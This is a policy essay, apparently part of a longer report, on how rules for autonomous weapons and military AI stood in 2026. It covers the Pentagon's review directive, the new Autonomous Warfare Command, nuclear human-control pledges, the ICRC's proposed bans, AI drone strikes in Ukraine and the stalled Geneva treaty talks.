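The directive doesn't explain which levels of human judgement are appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving this as unclear as it was in 2012. The directive is vague for a reason, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgement than a drone over a town. But the Pentagon's own officials decide how much is enough. The requirement is also about design, so a weapon that allows an officer to use judgement can meet it even if the officer never does.

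Contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. It requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the military can use them.

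| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at a tank formation that an operator has picked | No | A person selected the target |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | Choosing a type of target doesn't count as selecting one |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches | No | Urgent defence against objects is exempt |
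| Sentry gun that picks out and fires at people near a base | Yes | The exemption doesn't cover attacks on people |
| Program that hacks enemy computers by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber operations |
| Software that recommends targets to officers | Probably not | The directive covers only weapon systems |

These definitions are clearer than the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which caused trouble in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The tank-hunting drone was hard to classify under Anthropic's terms but is plainly autonomous under the directive.

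The written requirements for testing are demanding. Testers have to try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The military has to retest the weapon after software changes and watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests.

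The directive sets no maximum failure rate, however. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work, and defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels". One team might require 300 trials without a failure and another 30,000, and both could claim to have followed the directive. No single limit would suit every weapon, but the reviewers could set one for each before testing begins.

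The directive also lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and it requires trained operators and displays they can readily understand. The large screens on the *Vincennes* probably wouldn't meet that requirement, because they couldn't show the crew whether a plane was climbing.

The directive can't ensure that people are right about their targets. Its purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. The commanders who struck the school in Minab intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was, so the strike arguably wasn't an unintended engagement under the directive.

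### How often the Pentagon uses the review

In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). The prospect of a review may have discouraged officials from proposing weapons that would need one, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version made the process easier to follow, with a flowchart and an advisory working group, but added no major new limits.

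The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The tests would still apply, but the three officials would not have to check the results. This exception is risky because people most want to skip a check when the need is urgent. Before Minab, commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry.

The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still called for updated definitions. In November, Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) still gave "appropriate levels" of human judgement as the American position. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the department's leaders could rewrite it without asking Congress.

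### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's biggest change of 2026 was the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September. It will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Officials are to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start work by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will set up its own part of the command.

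A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the memo says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Unmanned drones aren't necessarily autonomous, since people fly many of them by remote control, and the directive still binds every commander who uses an autonomous weapon. But the mission is about speed, scale and cost, and Vincent's account of it includes nothing about human judgement. A commander whose success depends on fielding cheap drones quickly will have reason to want quick reviews and generous waivers.

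The command could also improve oversight. The military told Airwars that it had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in particular strikes. A single headquarters could record the use of AI in strikes by every drone, and compare failures that programmes working separately would not have known they shared. Nothing published so far requires the command to do either.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

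In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The next month Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

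The Lima statement and the act are both worth having because they rule out the worst arrangement, in which a machine launches missiles by itself. But the statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's software to check compliance. The act states a policy but sets no penalty for violating it.

The promises also cover only the last steps. Suppose AI detects an attack, estimates its size, rules out a false alarm and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to approve it. A person has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but everything the president knows about the attack came from the AI. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they committed to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", that commitment covers the warning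 as well as the order.

Better AI could make a president less careful about approving a nuclear launch. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects almost every attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Only about 1% of its warnings will be real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, everybody will trust the system after decades with hardly a false alarm, but still only about 9% of its warnings will be real. In a crisis, a real attack would be more likely, so a warning would be more credible. The president needs to know these odds as well as what the system reports.

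The American practice of seeking confirmation from both satellites and ground radar comes closer to ensuring an informed decision. Stanislav Petrov wanted the same kind of confirmation in 1983. The practice works only if the two sources are independent, and they would be less independent if one AI model interpreted both.

### One person's authority to launch

The term "human control" also doesn't specify how many people must be involved. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The officers who pass on the order check that it came from the president, and two of them have to act together to launch a land-based missile, but it is nobody's job to decide whether the order is wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president.

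Officers should refuse a clearly unlawful order, and some might. But a president who ordered a nuclear strike out of anger or confusion would not break any promise about human control. These promises address the fear that AI is too unpredictable to launch nuclear weapons, but not the fear that a leader is unreliable.

Some members of Congress have proposed that a president should need a declaration of war before using nuclear weapons first. Others have suggested that a second official should have to agree. The usual objection is that there may be no time to get approval, which is a serious concern if missiles are already on their way. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only first use, because the president then chooses when to act. A second person would also help guard against bad advice from AI, but only if that person had information other than the same advice.

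### The Red Cross's two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty with three parts.

1. A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain.
2. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Limits on all other autonomous weapons, including what they may attack, where, for how long, and how people supervise them.

The first ban covers only weapons that people don't understand well enough, so it would apply to fewer weapons as testing improved. The second would apply however well people understood the weapon. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) supports the second ban, arguing that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

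That principle is harder to apply consistently than it looks. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, and the second ban would allow this because the weapon was aimed at the tank. The Red Cross reasonably replies that a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, so the machine doesn't have to judge a person, and that soldiers who want to stop fighting can climb out. But this reply is partly about what machines can recognise, and anyone who thinks being killed by a machine is degrading should presumably object on behalf of the tank crew too.

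The limits in the third part get less attention than the bans, but they do the most to ensure an informed decision. The Red Cross suggests restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and keeping each use short. Duration matters because the operator's information goes out of date. Suppose civilians cross a field about once every ten hours, at random times, and an operator sees that it is clear and launches a drone. The chance that someone walks into the field during the attack is about 1.7% if the drone can attack for ten minutes and about 39% if it can attack for five hours, so an operator who approves the longer attack knows much less about what it will do.

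### Drones that found their own targets

In 2026 it emerged that Ukraine had tested a weapon that the second ban would forbid. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts that ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area, and AI picked the targets within it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. The attack was probably the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed anyone.

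Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, so his confidence isn't evidence that the system could tell a soldier from a farmer. It may not have needed to, if the army knew that only soldiers were in the field. Artillery also kills people in a chosen area without anyone picking them out, and it is less precise. But the drones search for people, so they could find someone shells would have missed, including a wounded man or one trying to surrender.

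Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone used AI to steer and had no link to a person. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

The table compares how different rules would have treated these two attacks and the American strike on the school in Minab. The last row is the advocacy group ARI's proposal to Congress.

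| Rule | Drones near Bakhmut | Drone in Zaporizhzhia | Missiles in Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| American senior review | Required | Unclear | Not required |
| Red Cross ban on unpredictable weapons | Unclear | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Red Cross limits on targets and places | Already banned | Forbids it | Allows it |
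| Five seconds for a human decision | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |

The ban on targeting people would have stopped the attack that, as far as anyone knows, killed only soldiers, but not the drone that killed three civilians, because its operators had aimed it at fuel tanks. The limits would have stopped that drone, since a petrol station is not military by nature and there were civilians nearby. This suggests that a treaty with the ban but without the limits would fail to stop many attacks that endanger civilians. It doesn't show that the ban is a mistake, because a weapon that targets people could kill far more civilians in a town than it did in that field.

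None of these rules would have prevented the strike on Minab, which killed many more people than the other two combined. People selected the school, so no rule about autonomous weapons applies to the strike. It was still subject to the ordinary laws of war, which the UN mission thought the US had probably broken.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to begin negotiating binding rules before the end of the year. They agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The convention's decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

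Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week.

1. Early on, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
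4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

An instrument could be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen as falling short.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The evidence against Russia is stronger. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and, by Løvold's own account, rejected the final drafts. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier, but it isn't clear whether it would have blocked negotiations alone.

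Other countries hold a range of positions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations and, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), wanted to finish them within a year. More than 100 states wanted a new law. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

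China has said for years that it supports a ban, but its 2022 paper for these talks defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as those that are lethal, indiscriminate, able to learn beyond what people expected, free of human control throughout, and impossible to switch off. A weapon with an off switch would seem to be acceptable, so China could sign a ban on these terms and give up very little.

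Even a strong treaty might not have covered the kind of AI that armies use most. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that the agenda was "very narrow" because it left out some uses of AI in war, including software that generates targets. In Gaza and Iran, people approved targets that such software had proposed, sometimes with little scrutiny.

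### Would restraint help a country's rivals?

The most common objection to all these rules is that they bind only the countries that keep them. An army that waits for a person to approve each attack may lose soldiers, territory or the war to an enemy that doesn't. A democracy that gave up autonomous weapons might protect nobody, because a country with no scruples about using them would win the war.

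Ukraine is the strongest example for this objection. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, it is defending itself, and jamming cuts the links to its drones. People who support a ban should admit that if drones that choose their own targets let Ukraine hold a trench with five people instead of 50, a ban would lead to more Ukrainian deaths.

Other countries have changed their minds about a weapon when they felt threatened. In 1997, after talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines, a group of states agreed a ban in a separate treaty. Russia, China and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave because of the danger from Russia. Løvold wants supporters of rules on AI weapons to look outside the convention too. The landmine treaty shows that this can work, since most of the world stopped using the mines, but also that members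 may leave when they most want the weapon.

A treaty limiting autonomy in weapons would be harder to check than one on mines. Inspectors can count mines, but a software update could let a drone that once needed a person's approval attack without it. So a country that kept the treaty would have good reason to worry that its enemy was cheating.

But the argument from rivalry only counts against restraint by one side. If both sides automate, neither gains an advantage, and both face more accidents with less time to correct them. Both therefore have reason to want an agreement, though each also has reason to doubt that the other would keep it.

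The argument also doesn't apply equally to every rule. Countries negotiating in Geneva didn't have to give up shooting down missiles, because the Red Cross proposal would allow it within limits, and the American directive doesn't require a senior review for it. Testing a weapon against an adaptive enemy makes it more useful in war. Checking targets can also make it more useful, by keeping a missile meant for a military base from hitting a school. A country whose nuclear missiles could survive an attack gains very little by letting a machine fire them a few minutes sooner.

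This leaves a smaller group of weapons for which restraint would put an army at a real disadvantage, mainly those that find and attack people or vehicles where jamming is heavy. Governments could allow some of them in limited areas, for short periods, after someone has checked the area for civilians. These limits would still weaken an army, but much less than a complete ban would.

### What a legal minimum should require

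Several proposals would legally require a minimum amount of human involvement. ARI's five-second minimum is easy to measure, but it ensures only that a person is present. France's standard of "appropriate control" could require much more human involvement or almost none, depending on which commander interprets it.

A better minimum would specify what the person has to know. Before a planned strike on a building, for example, the law could require an officer to look at a recent image and at one source that the targeting software hadn't used. Before launching an autonomous weapon, the officer would have to know who was in the area and when someone last checked. The army would record what the officer looked at, and the officer would have the authority to refuse. This rule would have applied to both Minab and Bakhmut, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine picks the target.

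Officers could still look at the image without thinking about it, and no law can prevent that. The rule would also slow an army down, so it would need an exception for incoming missiles and probably for soldiers under fire. The exception should cover only urgency that the enemy creates. If it covered anything a commander called urgent, it would have covered Minab, where the hurry came from the Pentagon's own timetable.

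A duty to check the area before launching a drone would also make it easier to hold people responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone loses its link and then kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen. He wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Proving that an officer launched a drone without checking the area would be simpler than proving what the officer intended it to do an hour later.
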